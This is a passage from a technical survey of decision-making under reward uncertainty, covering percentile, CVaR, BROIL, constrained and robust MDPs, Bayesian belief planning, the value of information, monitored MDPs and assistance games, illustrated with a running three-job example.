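The agent may miss the guarantee with probability δ. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) gives 0.05 as a practical value for δ. A policy's value at risk is the best guarantee it can meet with probability 1 − δ. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses "percentile", "quantile" and "value at risk" interchangeably, and notes that requiring full confidence (δ = 0) gives the worst-case approach.

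In the three-job example, if δ is below 1/2, the guarantee has to hold under both R1 and R2, so the agent takes C, which guarantees 4. If δ is 1/2 or more, the agent may ignore one candidate, so it takes A, which guarantees 10 only under the other candidate. With so few candidates, the criterion jumps from the most cautious choice to the most optimistic one.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied when a planner can compute the best policy by this criterion. The good case is a vector of rewards with a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. A policy's return f·R is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it is normal too, and its guarantee is

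f·R̄ − z · √( fᵀ Θ f )

where R̄ is the mean reward, Θ the covariance matrix of the rewards, and z the number of standard deviations that matches the confidence 1 − δ (1.64 for 95%). For any confidence of at least 50%, maximising this over the valid occupancy measures is a second-order cone program, a generalisation of linear programming that standard solvers handle efficiently.

Suppose the reward for A is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, while C pays 4 for certain. A's guarantee is 5 − 5z, so the agent prefers C at any confidence above 58%. Suppose there is also a job A′ whose reward has the same distribution as A's but is independent of it. Taking each with probability 1/2 keeps the mean at 5 and lowers the standard deviation to 3.5. At 60% confidence, the mixture guarantees 4.10, compared with 3.73 for A alone and 4 for C. A rule that takes less computation would subtract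 z standard deviations from each reward separately and run an ordinary MDP solver. That rule ignores the benefit of diversification, because it adds up the penalties as if the rewards were perfectly correlated.

Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty*, illustrated the method with a machine that ages through 50 states. A repair costs 130 on average in most states, with little variance, but 100 in the last state, with a variance of 800. The last repair is cheapest if only the averages are compared, but an owner who wants to be 99% sure of covering the bill must set aside about 166 for it, compared with about 140 for a repair one state earlier, where the variance is 20.

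For general reward distributions, the problem is NP-hard even when the agent knows the transition probabilities. For example, with 100 equally likely reward functions and δ = 0.05, the guarantee may fail under any five of them. A linear program can find the best policy for the other 95 once the planner has chosen which five to exclude, but there are about 75 million ways to choose them.

The normal case also requires the planner to know the distribution exactly, as *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) points out. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) assumes only partial knowledge, such as bounds on the mean and covariance, and requires the guarantee to hold for every distribution consistent with that knowledge. If the rewards can take any value, this version is again a second-order cone program for several kinds of partial knowledge. In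 *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the planner has nested sets, each with a probability that it contains the true parameters. For example, the planner might know that A's reward is between 0 and 10, and between 4 and 6 with probability 0.8. The lowest mean consistent with this is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, so a planner that maximises the lowest possible mean would take C.

### Conditional value at risk

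The percentile criterion does not account for how bad the outcome is when the guarantee fails. If A yielded 10 with probability 0.96 and −1,000 with probability 0.04, its value at risk for δ = 0.05 would still be 10, and the agent would choose it over C.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction δ of the distribution. For a continuous distribution, this is the expected return given that the return is at or below the value at risk. With a finite list of candidates, the boundary of the worst fraction may fall in the middle of a candidate's probability, and the following definition handles both cases:

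CVaR(X) = max over σ of ( σ − E[ max(0, σ − X) ] / δ )

For the job whose reward might be −1,000, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of a 4% chance of −1,000 and a 1% chance of 10, so the job's CVaR is (0.04 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × 10)/0.05 = −798.

In the original example, the worst half of the distribution is the worse of the two candidates, so CVaR with δ = 1/2 equals the worst return. With δ = 3/4, the worst part for an agent that takes A contains all of R2 and half of R1. A's CVaR is then (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 3.3, still below C's 4. The agent switches from C to A when δ exceeds 5/6.

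CVaR is also the lowest expected return over all beliefs that multiply each candidate's probability by at most 1/δ, which explains that threshold. With δ = 5/6, the probability of R1 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and at 0.4 the mean payoffs of A and C are equal. A CVaR planner therefore maximizes mean reward while allowing for a limited error in its probabilities.

### Balancing the mean and the tail

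Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two measures. Their method, BROIL, starts from a distribution over reward functions, usually one inferred from demonstrations, and chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[ J(π, R) ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR( J(π, R) )

With λ = 1 the agent plans for the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail. In the three-job example with δ = 1/2, A scores 5λ and C scores 4 for every λ. The agent therefore takes C when λ is below 0.8 and A when it is above.

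Unlike the percentile problem, BROIL is a linear program. Let p₁, …, p_N be the probabilities of the sampled reward functions. The planner adds one variable σ and one shortfall variable zᵢ for each sample, and maximises

λ · Σᵢ pᵢ (f·Rᵢ) + (1 − λ) · ( σ − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / δ )

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − f·Rᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0 and the flow equations for f. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

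They also offer a second version, which replaces the return with the margin over the demonstrator, J(π, R) − J(π_E, R), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. This shifts the zero point of each candidate reward function, which affects CVaR as it does maximin. Suppose the demonstrator always takes B. Relative to B, job A gains 10 under R1 and loses 6 under R2, while C gains 4 under R1 and loses 2 under R2. The agent now copies the demonstrator when λ is below 2/3, takes C between 2/3 and 0.8, and takes A above 0.8.

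The first test modeled a machine with four stages of wear. Leaving it alone had a low average cost, but the cost distribution had a long tail that grew as the machine aged. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and δ = 0.01, the planner never replaced parts at λ = 1. At λ = 0, it always replaced them in the last stage and did so with some probability in the two before. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail while slightly lowering the average return.

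In the second test, the agent saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white, but the demonstration did not cover the corner that had a short cut through red. The mean-reward policy took the short cut. The margin version with λ = 0 avoided all red cells. The version based on plain returns crossed a single red cell, because white cells might also be costly and a longer route would pass through more of them. Caution therefore meant staying close to the demonstrator's behaviour in the margin version, but finishing quickly in the version based on plain returns.

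Brown and colleagues found that BROIL had better average and tail performance than two established methods for learning from demonstrations. They measured performance over the same sample of reward functions that BROIL had used for planning. Since BROIL solves its problem exactly, no other policy could have had a higher weighted score, which combines average and tail performance, on that sample. The comparison shows how far the other methods fall short on this score, but not whether maximizing it leads to better behaviour under the demonstrator's actual reward function.

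### The policy-gradient version

The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous states and unknown dynamics with a policy-gradient method, which improves a policy by making actions that turned out well more likely. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score these trajectories under every sampled reward function, which gives an estimated return vᵢ for each.
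3. Find the σ that attains the maximum in the definition of CVaR. It is always one of the vᵢ, so the program can simply try them all.
4. Update the policy, giving reward function i the weight pᵢ · (λ + (1 − λ)/δ) if vᵢ is at most σ, and pᵢ · λ otherwise.

Scoring the same trajectories under many reward functions takes computation but no extra experience. With λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, a reward function in the worst 5% has six times the influence of an equally likely one outside it. The worst 5% changes during training because once the policy improves under one reward function, another becomes the worst.

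Step 4 is approximate because it counts the candidate at the boundary in full even when only part of its probability belongs to the worst fraction. In the three-job example with δ = 3/4, an agent that mostly takes A would give the CVaR under R1 a weight of 2/3 when the correct weight is 1/3. The error is small when there are many samples.

In one test, a robot had to reach a goal past a region that was worth 5 per step on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. With a high λ the robot drove straight through the region, and as λ fell it took a wider path around it. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues suggest that the cause is CVaR's abrupt change in weight at the boundary, but a smooth risk measure gave similar results.

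Other tests used a distribution inferred from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The most informative baseline is Bayesian REX, which uses the same inferred distribution but plans for its mean.

| Task | Measure | Planning for the mean | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting litter | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Collecting litter | Steps in the forbidden region | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
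| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In the litter task, the demonstrators' preferred trajectories also spent more time in the permitted white area. The mean reward function therefore gave being in that area about as much weight as picking up litter, so the robot had little reason to pick any up. Many of the candidate reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, so a policy that had to do reasonably well under those candidates couldn't rely on staying there. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it received, compared with 1.7 for the best of five other methods.

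These results are consistent with the theorem about the mean reward, because the theorem concerns the average over the inferred distribution and the tests used one true reward function. With only a few comparisons, the inferred mean estimated that function poorly. The size of the advantage is less certain, since Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ in the litter and Boxing tasks, and the arm and Boxing results come from three training runs each.

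### Constrained MDPs

The alternative to blending a bad outcome into the objective is to limit it. A constrained MDP does this with limits ξ₁, …, ξ_K on the expected totals of the costs d₁, …, d_K. Written with occupancy measures, the problem is

maximise Σ f(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to Σ f(s, a) · dₖ(s, a) ≤ ξₖ for every k

together with the flow equations and f ≥ 0. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, recall the standard result that this linear program finds an optimal policy, even compared with policies that use the whole history.

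The optimal policy may have to randomise. Suppose A uses one unit of a scarce material, the other jobs use none, and the agent may use half a unit on average. With the mean payoffs of 5, 3 and 4, the best policy takes A and C with probability 1/2 each, for a return of 4.5. A deterministic agent could reduce A's discounted use of material by waiting, but it would have to wait seven times, and A would then be worth only 2.4, so its best choice is C, with a return of 4.

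Every corner of the set of occupancy measures corresponds to a deterministic policy, and without cost limits, the linear program always has a solution at a corner. A cost limit cuts through the set and creates new corners on its edges, each a mix of two deterministic policies. At a corner, f has at most as many positive entries as there are visited states and cost limits combined. Each visited state needs at least one action, so K limits allow at most K additional actions. With a single limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

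### A floor under every candidate

Uncertainty about the reward fits directly into this framework. The agent maximises the mean return and requires at least bᵢ under each candidate:

maximise f·R̄ subject to f·Rᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i

Each floor on return is equivalent to an upper limit on cost, where the cost is the negative of the reward. In the three-job example, let the floor be 2 under both candidates. An agent that takes A with probability q and C otherwise gets 4 + 6q under R1 and 4 − 4q under R2. The return under R2 must be at least 2, so q can be at most 1/2. The mean return rises with q, so the agent does best at q = 1/2, where the mean is 4.5, compared with 5 without the floor.

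As the floor rises from 0, where the agent takes A, to 4, where it takes C, the mean return falls by 1/4 for each unit. No policy can meet a higher floor, since 4 is the maximin return. The owner can also express the floors as limits on regret, in which case the lowest limit the agent can meet is the minimax regret, 3.6.

The price of 1/4 corresponds to the switch at λ = 0.8, where the objective gives the worst return 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 as much weight as the mean and all mixtures of A and C score the same. With any other λ, the agent takes one job or the other. An owner can't reliably get an even mixture by adjusting λ, but can by setting a floor. A floor is also easier to explain to someone who knows the smallest return they can accept. The disadvantage is that the agent enforces the floor as strictly for a very unlikely candidate as for a likely one, unless the owner lowers the floor for the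 unlikely candidate.

### Nominal and worst-case performance

A planner may have a best guess at the reward function and a region of alternatives, but no probabilities. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, weight the return under the best guess, which they call the nominal reward, against the worst return in the region:

λ · f·r_nominal + (1 − λ) · min over r in U of f·r

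If rewards in different states vary independently, within limits given by linear inequalities, then finding the worst reward function for a fixed f is a linear program. Its dual, an equivalent maximisation problem, can be merged with the planner's own maximisation into a single linear program. This step doesn't work for regret, because the opponent also chooses a rival policy.

Xu and Mannor's algorithm solves the problem for λ = 0 and then gradually raises λ to 1. Each policy remains optimal up to some threshold, where the algorithm moves to a neighbouring corner of the program. This produces the whole curve of efficient trade-offs, so the owner can pick a point on it instead of choosing λ in advance. In the three-job example, with the mean reward as the nominal one, the curve is a straight line from C, with a nominal return of 4 and a worst return of 4, to A, with a nominal return of 5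 and a worst return of 0.

In Xu and Mannor's machine-maintenance example, the policy that minimised nominal cost had a nominal cost of 16.8 and a worst-case cost of 29.3. The most cautious policy had a nominal cost of 18.8, about 12% higher, and a worst-case cost of 25.7, about 12% lower. When they drew costs at random from the uncertainty region, the nominal policy had the lowest average cost, but the policies that gave more weight to the worst case did better on measures that penalise large deviations.

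The approach depends on knowing the transitions. Xu and Mannor give an example in which the transitions are uncertain and the agent can reach the same state by two routes. On one route, the agent arrives only if the worst-case transitions hold, so it should prepare for the worst. On the other, it also arrives under the nominal transitions, so it should take a gamble that is good under those. The best action depends on how the agent got there, so the planner can no longer consider only memoryless policies. This can't happen when only the rewards are uncertain, because the agent reaches each state with the same probability under all candidate reward functions.

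### Budgets for deviations

If every reward can fall to the bottom of its interval at once, a worst-case plan protects the agent against an unlikely outcome. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits the number of parameters that may deviate from their nominal values to k. The planner sets k, and an adversary chooses which parameters to change.

Suppose an agent visits ten sites and chooses job A or job C at each. Job A nominally yields a reward of 10 but may yield nothing, independently at each site, while job C always yields 4. If all ten A jobs may fail, the agent chooses C everywhere and guarantees a total of 40. If at most three may fail, it chooses A everywhere and guarantees 70. Choosing A everywhere remains better as long as at most five jobs may fail, and the two plans tie at six.

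Mannor, Mebel and Xu show that an optimal randomised policy can be computed in polynomial time when only the rewards are uncertain. The opponent's best reply to a given policy is easy to find. Each reward's possible drop is multiplied by how often the policy collects it, and the opponent lowers the k rewards with the largest products. The planner can add the constraints for these replies to the linear program as needed.

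Randomising can greatly increase the reward a policy guarantees. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) gives an example with two actions that each have a reward of 1, where one of the rewards may fall to 0. Taking each action with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, while either action alone guarantees nothing. Some owners cannot use a randomised policy, and Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even with two stages and a single deviating reward.

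In their proof, the agent first moves at random to one of 3n states, with various probabilities, and then chooses one of n final states that each give a reward of 1. One of these rewards can fall to 0. In the worst case this happens in the final state the agent is most likely to reach, so its guaranteed expected reward is 1 minus the probability of reaching that state. This guarantee is highest, at 1 − 1/n, when the agent reaches all n final states with equal probability. A randomised policy achieves this by choosing a final state uniformly at random. A deterministic policy must assign each of the 3n states to a single final state, so matching that guarantee requires dividing the 3n probabilities into n groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem.

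For two stages and one deviation, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees close to a fifth of the best deterministic return. For longer processes with larger budgets, they show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that return unless P = NP.

### Uncertain costs and limits

The cost in a constraint can be as uncertain as the reward. Suppose the agent may still use half a unit of material on average, but A uses either 0.5 or 1.5 units, with equal probability. The mean is 1, so a planner that averages the costs takes A half the time, as before. If A uses 1.5 units, the expected use is 0.75, which exceeds the limit. To stay within the limit in both cases, the agent can take A with probability at most 1/3, for a mean return of 4.33. Replacing an uncertain cost with its mean is correct only if the limit applies to the average over the candidate cost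 functions. An owner who wants the limit to hold under the true cost function needs a separate constraint for each candidate.

When costs have a continuous distribution, a constraint may have to hold with high probability instead of certainty. Varagapriya and colleagues require all the limits to hold at once with probability p, and minimise the level that the main cost stays below with a given probability. Even checking whether a given policy satisfies such a joint constraint is NP-hard, so they assume a particular form of dependence between the costs, which lets them split the joint constraint into one for each cost. With two costs and p = 0.9, for example, it is enough for each limit to hold with probability 0.95 if the costs are independent, or 0.9 if they move together perfectly.

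The safety margin depends on what the planner knows about the cost distribution. To satisfy a single constraint with 90% confidence, the planner must keep the expected cost 1.28 standard deviations below the limit if costs are normally distributed, or √(0.9/0.1) = 3 standard deviations below it if only the means and covariances are known. Varagapriya and colleagues tested several such approximations on a queue, where the controller reduces waiting while limiting the costs of service and of turning customers away. One method based on the range of each cost was so conservative that it found an acceptable policy in at most 3 of 50 cases for each setting. Another method, which used the ranges and means differently, came closest to the true optimum among those that didn't assume a known distribution.

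*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines a constrained robust MDP with uncertain transitions, in which the policy maximises its worst-case return and must satisfy every constraint under the worst-case transitions. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) also applies robust optimisation to uncertain transitions. These problems are harder than those with uncertain costs because a policy's occupancy measure changes with the transitions, so the constraints are no longer linear in one fixed f.

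An uncertain limit adds no new difficulty. If A uses one unit and the limit is either 0.25 or 0.5, the agent takes A with probability 0.25 to satisfy both limits. If the costs are known and the limit has a continuous distribution, the planner uses the value that the limit exceeds with the required probability. If the costs and the limit ξ are both uncertain, the planner can subtract the limit from the costs. In the three-job process, subtracting ξ from the cost of each job and 0.1ξ from the cost of each wait lowers every policy's total cost by ξ, so the new limit is 0 for certain.

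## The unknown reward as a hidden state

An agent that can learn about its reward function while acting has to consider both the information and the reward it expects from each action. When the reward function is fixed, a hidden-model MDP can model both considerations. A hidden-model MDP is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state, here the identity of the true reward function, never changes.

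### Planning over beliefs

Let s be the visible part of the state and b(i) the agent's belief in Ri, which it updates by Bayes' rule as before. The pair (s, b) contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so the agent can plan as if (s, b) were the state of an ordinary MDP. Its Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it, is

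V(s, b) = maxₐ [ Σᵢ b(i) · Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σₒ Pr(o | b) · V(s′, bₒ) ]

where the second sum runs over the next states s′ and the third over the possible observations o. Pr(o | b) is the probability of o under the current belief, and bₒ is the belief after o.

The first term is the mean reward under the current belief. If observations carry no information about the reward, bₒ is always equal to b, and what remains is the Bellman equation of an MDP with the mean reward. Otherwise the information has its effect through V(s′, bₒ). The expected return of any fixed plan is linear in the belief, and V is the largest of these linear functions, so V is convex. The updated beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to b. Together these two facts give

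Σₒ Pr(o | b) · V(s′, bₒ) ≥ V(s′, b)

The difference between the two sides is the value of the observation. It is never negative, and it is zero when a single plan is optimal at every updated belief. An agent that solves the equation exactly therefore needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

### What a test is worth

In the three-job example, suppose the agent can buy a test that identifies the right reward function with probability 0.8, costs 1 and takes no time. Without the test, the agent takes A for an expected payoff of 5. If the test indicates R1, the agent's belief in R1 rises to 0.8, and it takes A for an expected payoff of 8. If the test indicates R2, the belief in R1 falls to 0.2, and the agent takes B for an expected payoff of 4.8. Both results are equally likely, so the expected payoff with the test is 6.4 before subtracting its cost. The test raises the expected payoff by 1.4 and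 costs 1, so the agent should buy it.

A second test is not worthwhile. After a first message of "R1", the agent would take A whatever the second message was, so the second test is worth nothing. After "R2", a second "R2" would raise the value of B to 5.65, and an "R1" would return the belief to 1/2, where A is worth 5. The expected value is 5.44, a gain of 0.64, which is less than the 1 deducted for the test. An agent that knew the reward function would earn 8 on average, so perfect information is worth 3, and no series of tests can be worth more.

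The value of the test also depends on the initial belief. One test is worth running if the probability of R1 is between about 0.24 and 0.56. Its value peaks at 2.08 when that probability is 0.4, where A and C have equal mean payoffs. If the test took as long as one wait, the agent would expect 0.9 × 6.4 − 1 = 4.76 from testing, so it should take A without testing.

### Why exact planning is hard

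A plan for a POMDP has to specify an action for every sequence of observations. With four actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4³¹ (about 5 billion billion) plans for five steps. Finding the best plan for a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The agent sees s, so its belief covers only the candidate reward functions and not every combination of candidate and state. Because the reward function never changes, a candidate that an observation rules out stays ruled out, and the order of the observations doesn't affect the belief. For example, ten tests can produce 1,024 sequences of messages but only 11 different beliefs, one for each possible number of "R1" messages.

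The problem remains hard when there are many candidates and many kinds of test. Finding the order of testing that identifies the right candidate at the lowest expected cost is NP-hard, even if every test gives a reliable yes or no, so planners use approximations in practice.

### Bayes-adaptive planning

Bayes-adaptive planning starts with a prior chosen so that a few numbers can describe the belief before and after every observation. The planner adds these numbers to the state and still solves the Bellman equation, working backwards from a final step.

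Silver's gamma prior is of this kind, since each observed reward changes only its two parameters, v and w. In the earlier example, v is 3, w is 20 and the agent expects an uncertain job to pay 10. Suppose the agent has two days, sees what it is paid, and could instead do a job that always pays 10.5. If it starts with the uncertain job, it should repeat that job on the second day only if the first day's pay was above 11.5, because its estimate is then above 10.5. Averaged over the possible first-day payments, its expected pay on the second day is 11.84. Its expected total is then 21.84, compared with 21 if it starts with the certain job, so it should start with the uncertain job even though that job has the lower mean.

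With more days, the planner has to cover a growing range of values for w, and it needs a pair of numbers for each unknown reward. It can store values on a grid and interpolate, or look only a few steps ahead, but both become impractical as the number of unknown rewards grows.

### Tree search

An agent doesn't need a plan for every possible belief, only a good action for its current one. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, describes a popular method for finding one, Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP). It builds a tree of possible actions and observations by repeated simulation. For a hidden reward function, each simulation has four steps:

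1. Draw a reward function from the current belief and keep it for the whole simulation.
2. At each node of the tree, take the action with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / Nₐ). Q is the action's average return so far, N the number of visits to the node, Nₐ the number of times the search has tried this action there, and c a constant.
3. Draw an observation and go to the node for that action and observation. Repeat from step 2 until the simulation leaves the tree.
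4. Add a node at that point, finish with random actions, and include the resulting return in the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return. The method never applies Bayes' rule explicitly. A sampled reward function reaches a node only if its simulation produces the observations on the path to it, so with enough simulations, the reward functions at each node occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

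The method tends to undervalue information that the agent will use much later. In the three-job example, the first simulations that buy the test continue with a random job, so they return 3 on average (the jobs' mean of 4, minus the price), while those that take A return 5. The average for the test rises towards its true value of 5.4 only once the tree has separate branches for the two messages and the search has found the best job in each. If ten other actions came between the test and the job, those branches would be deep in the tree, and a search with limited time might stop choosing the test before reaching them. Pokharel adds an entropy term, which measures uncertainty, to the rule in step 2 so that the search tries information-gathering actions more often. On a hallway navigation problem, this performed significantly better than standard POMCP.

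### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs. The agent draws one reward function from its belief, follows the best policy for that function for a whole episode, then updates its belief and draws again. One of the exploring agents in Dimitrakakis's simulations did the same with uncertain dynamics.

Suppose the three-job process restarts every day under the same reward function, and the agent sees what it is paid. On the first day, it takes A or B with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 4. Either job's pay reveals the reward function, so the agent earns 8 a day on average from then on. Its expected total is 1 lower than that of an agent that takes A on the first day, which is a small difference over a long run.

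For a single choice, however, posterior sampling does poorly. It earns 4, whereas maximizing the mean reward earns 5, and it never takes C. It also never gives up reward to run a test, however small the loss, because it plans each episode as if the reward function were known, which would make a test useless. It learns only from what it happens to observe while following its policies.

### Looking one observation ahead

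The myopic rule compares acting now with making one more observation and then acting. It selects the observation if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The rule gave the right answers for the test that costs 1.

Now suppose that each test reduces the reward by only 0.1 and the belief in R1 is 0.8. One more test can't change the choice of A, so the myopic rule gives it zero value and the agent stops testing. But with probability 0.32 that test would indicate R2 and return the belief to 1/2, where a further test is worth 1.4. Allowing for a second test is therefore worth 0.32 × 1.4 = 0.45, while the expected reduction in reward from testing is 0.13. The agent should continue, and the myopic rule fails because the observations are valuable only in combination.

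Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, find a condition under which an agent can safely stop observing. Their agent moves along a line with a known reward at one end and an uncertain reward at the other. It receives noisy observations of the uncertain reward at set times, and pays for time and effort. Its belief is a normal distribution, so its mean and variance join the agent's position in the state. With a noise standard deviation of σ, the (j + 1)th observation can raise the expected value of the better reward by at most

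σ / √( 2π · j · (j + 1) )

This maximum occurs when the two rewards look equally good. It falls with every observation, because each one moves the estimate less than the last. Let K be the penalty for waiting for the next observation and C the largest penalty for travelling to the reward that currently looks better. Once the maximum is no larger than K − C, the benefit of later observations, alone or together, cannot outweigh the penalty for waiting. In the numerical example, σ is 0.5, K is 0.05 and C is about 0.025, so the agent can ignore all observations after the eighth.

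The condition is useful only if waiting for one observation costs more than travelling to a reward. In Wang and colleagues' own simulations of this system, waiting cost less, so the condition does not apply there.

### Delay and movement

In those simulations, information affected when agents moved and in which direction. With at most two observations, agents delayed most often when the difference between the rewards was small relative to the noise and little was lost by waiting. In one run, the second observation left the estimate of the uncertain reward at 1.10, compared with a known reward of 1, but reduced its variance. The best control still changed, so the mean alone did not determine it.

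In another test, the standard deviation of the noise fell from 0.4 at the known reward to 0.1 at the uncertain one. An agent whose first observation slightly favoured the known reward then moved towards the uncertain reward to observe it more accurately. With constant noise, an agent in the same position drifted towards the known reward. The second observation raised the agent's estimate of the uncertain reward to 1.01, but by then the difference was too small to justify turning back.

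### Paying to see the reward

The belief update depends on Lᵢ(o), the probability of observation o if Rᵢ is right. When the agent sees its exact rewards, this is 1 if Rᵢ gives the reward it received and 0 otherwise. In the daily version of the example, the agent learns which candidate is right after one day of A or B, but learns nothing from a day of C because the reward for C is 4 under both candidates. If the probability of R1 is 0.38, C has the highest mean reward for a single day, but an agent with two days left should start with A. It can then expect 3.8 on the first day and 7.5 on the second, compared with 4 a day from C.

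Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that always receives its reward but sees it only if it pays a fee. If the agent pays, it updates its belief as above. Otherwise its belief doesn't change. With n days left and equal probabilities, paying to see the result of job A on the first day raises the expected pay on each later day from 5 to 8, so the gain is 3(n − 1) minus the fee. A fee of 5 is worth paying with three days left but not with two. The calculation is much harder with noisy rewards and many actions. Krueger and colleagues describe it as intractable even for bandits, which have several actions but only one state, and propose heuristics instead.

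The value of observing a reward depends on the choices it could affect. In an example from *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), the agent must pass through a series of states before it reaches a fork. Because observation carries a penalty, the agent should observe rewards only at the fork; it will collect the earlier ones whatever it does. If the fork comes at the start, every later reward could affect the choice of route, so the agent should observe them all.

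Sometimes the agent cannot see its reward even for a fee. In a monitored MDP, a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent's task stays the same, but it no longer sees any rewards. The setting in which the agent can ask to see its reward for a fee is a special case. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can turn monitoring on by pressing a button, but it loses reward for as long as monitoring stays on. The optimal policy leaves monitoring off and collects a reward that the agent never sees.

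A missing reward changes the belief only when the monitor hides rewards selectively, based on their size. Suppose a supervisor reports the pay for job A only when it is 0. If the supervisor reports nothing after A, the pay was not 0, so R1 is right.

An agent may never be able to observe some rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that each of these has its lowest possible value and plan for the best return under that assumption. Their algorithm also adds a bonus to its estimates of the rewards it has observed, and this bonus shrinks with experience. Because the worst-case assumption could keep the algorithm from discovering rewards that are merely hard to observe, it runs a separate exploration routine to find them. It learned faster than an earlier method on more than 48 benchmarks.

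This worst-case assumption treats each hidden reward separately, and an agent with a joint distribution over the rewards can do better. If the pay for job A is never visible, the cautious agent assumes it is 0 and settles for C or B. An agent that knows R1 and R2 are the only candidates can do B once, see that it pays 0, and infer that A pays 10.

### Learning from comparisons

The agent can also ask a person which of two stretches of behaviour is better. The standard model of the answers, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability of preferring the first as

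exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two stretches. For a comparison of A with C, the model predicts that the person prefers A with probability 0.998 under R1 and 0.018 under R2, so one answer almost settles the matter. With rewards a tenth as large, the probabilities would be 0.65 and 0.40. As with an expert's behaviour, the strength of the evidence depends on the assumed scale.

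*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train simulated robot arms when the rewards and dynamics are both unknown. It trains several models each of the reward, the dynamics and the long-run value, and measures uncertainty by how much the models disagree. While comparisons are still available, it plans for the predicted return plus a bonus for uncertainty, and favours comparisons with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Once the comparisons are used up, it switches to a policy learned along the way. On average, it needed less experience than earlier comparison-based methods, though the answers came from the true reward function rather than from people.

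The bonus is a substitute for the value of information in the Bellman equation. It is easier to compute, but it measures the agent's uncertainty without accounting for whether resolving it could change a later decision. When the probability of R1 is 0.38, even a small bonus makes the agent take A over C. This is right only if the agent has another day to use what it learns. Restricting the bonus to the period when the program can still ask questions partly solves this problem.

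### Assistance games

A person's ordinary actions are evidence about the reward too, if the person knows it and the agent is there to help. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. If the human's policy is fixed and known, the assistant's problem is a POMDP. The usual model of the human is the one that Ramachandran and Amir use for their expert, here with β for the confidence in the human:

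Lᵢ(a) = exp( β · Qᵢ(s, a) ) / Σ exp( β · Qᵢ(s, a′) )

where Qᵢ is the best long-run return under Ri and the sum runs over the human's possible actions a′.

Suppose the assistant watches its owner do one of the three jobs and then does one itself. With β = 0.5, seeing the owner choose A raises the assistant's belief in R1 from 1/2 to 0.96. Seeing the owner choose C lowers it to 0.15, because C is a smaller mistake under R2 than under R1. The assistant should do B in that case. With β = 0.1, seeing the owner choose C only lowers the belief to 0.45, and the assistant should do A. The assistant's decision therefore depends on its model of the owner as well as on the owner's behaviour.

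*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that a human in an assistance game has a reason to adapt to being watched and teach the assistant, by choosing actions that make the goal clear. Teaching can make assistance much more efficient than imitation, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the assistant misinterprets how the human's actions signal the goal.

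### Literal and pragmatic readings

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a small building game to show how much the reading matters. The game starts with a stack of two blocks. The human places a third block and the robot places a fourth, each either at the side or on top. Goal 1 needs both new blocks at the side, and goal 2 needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

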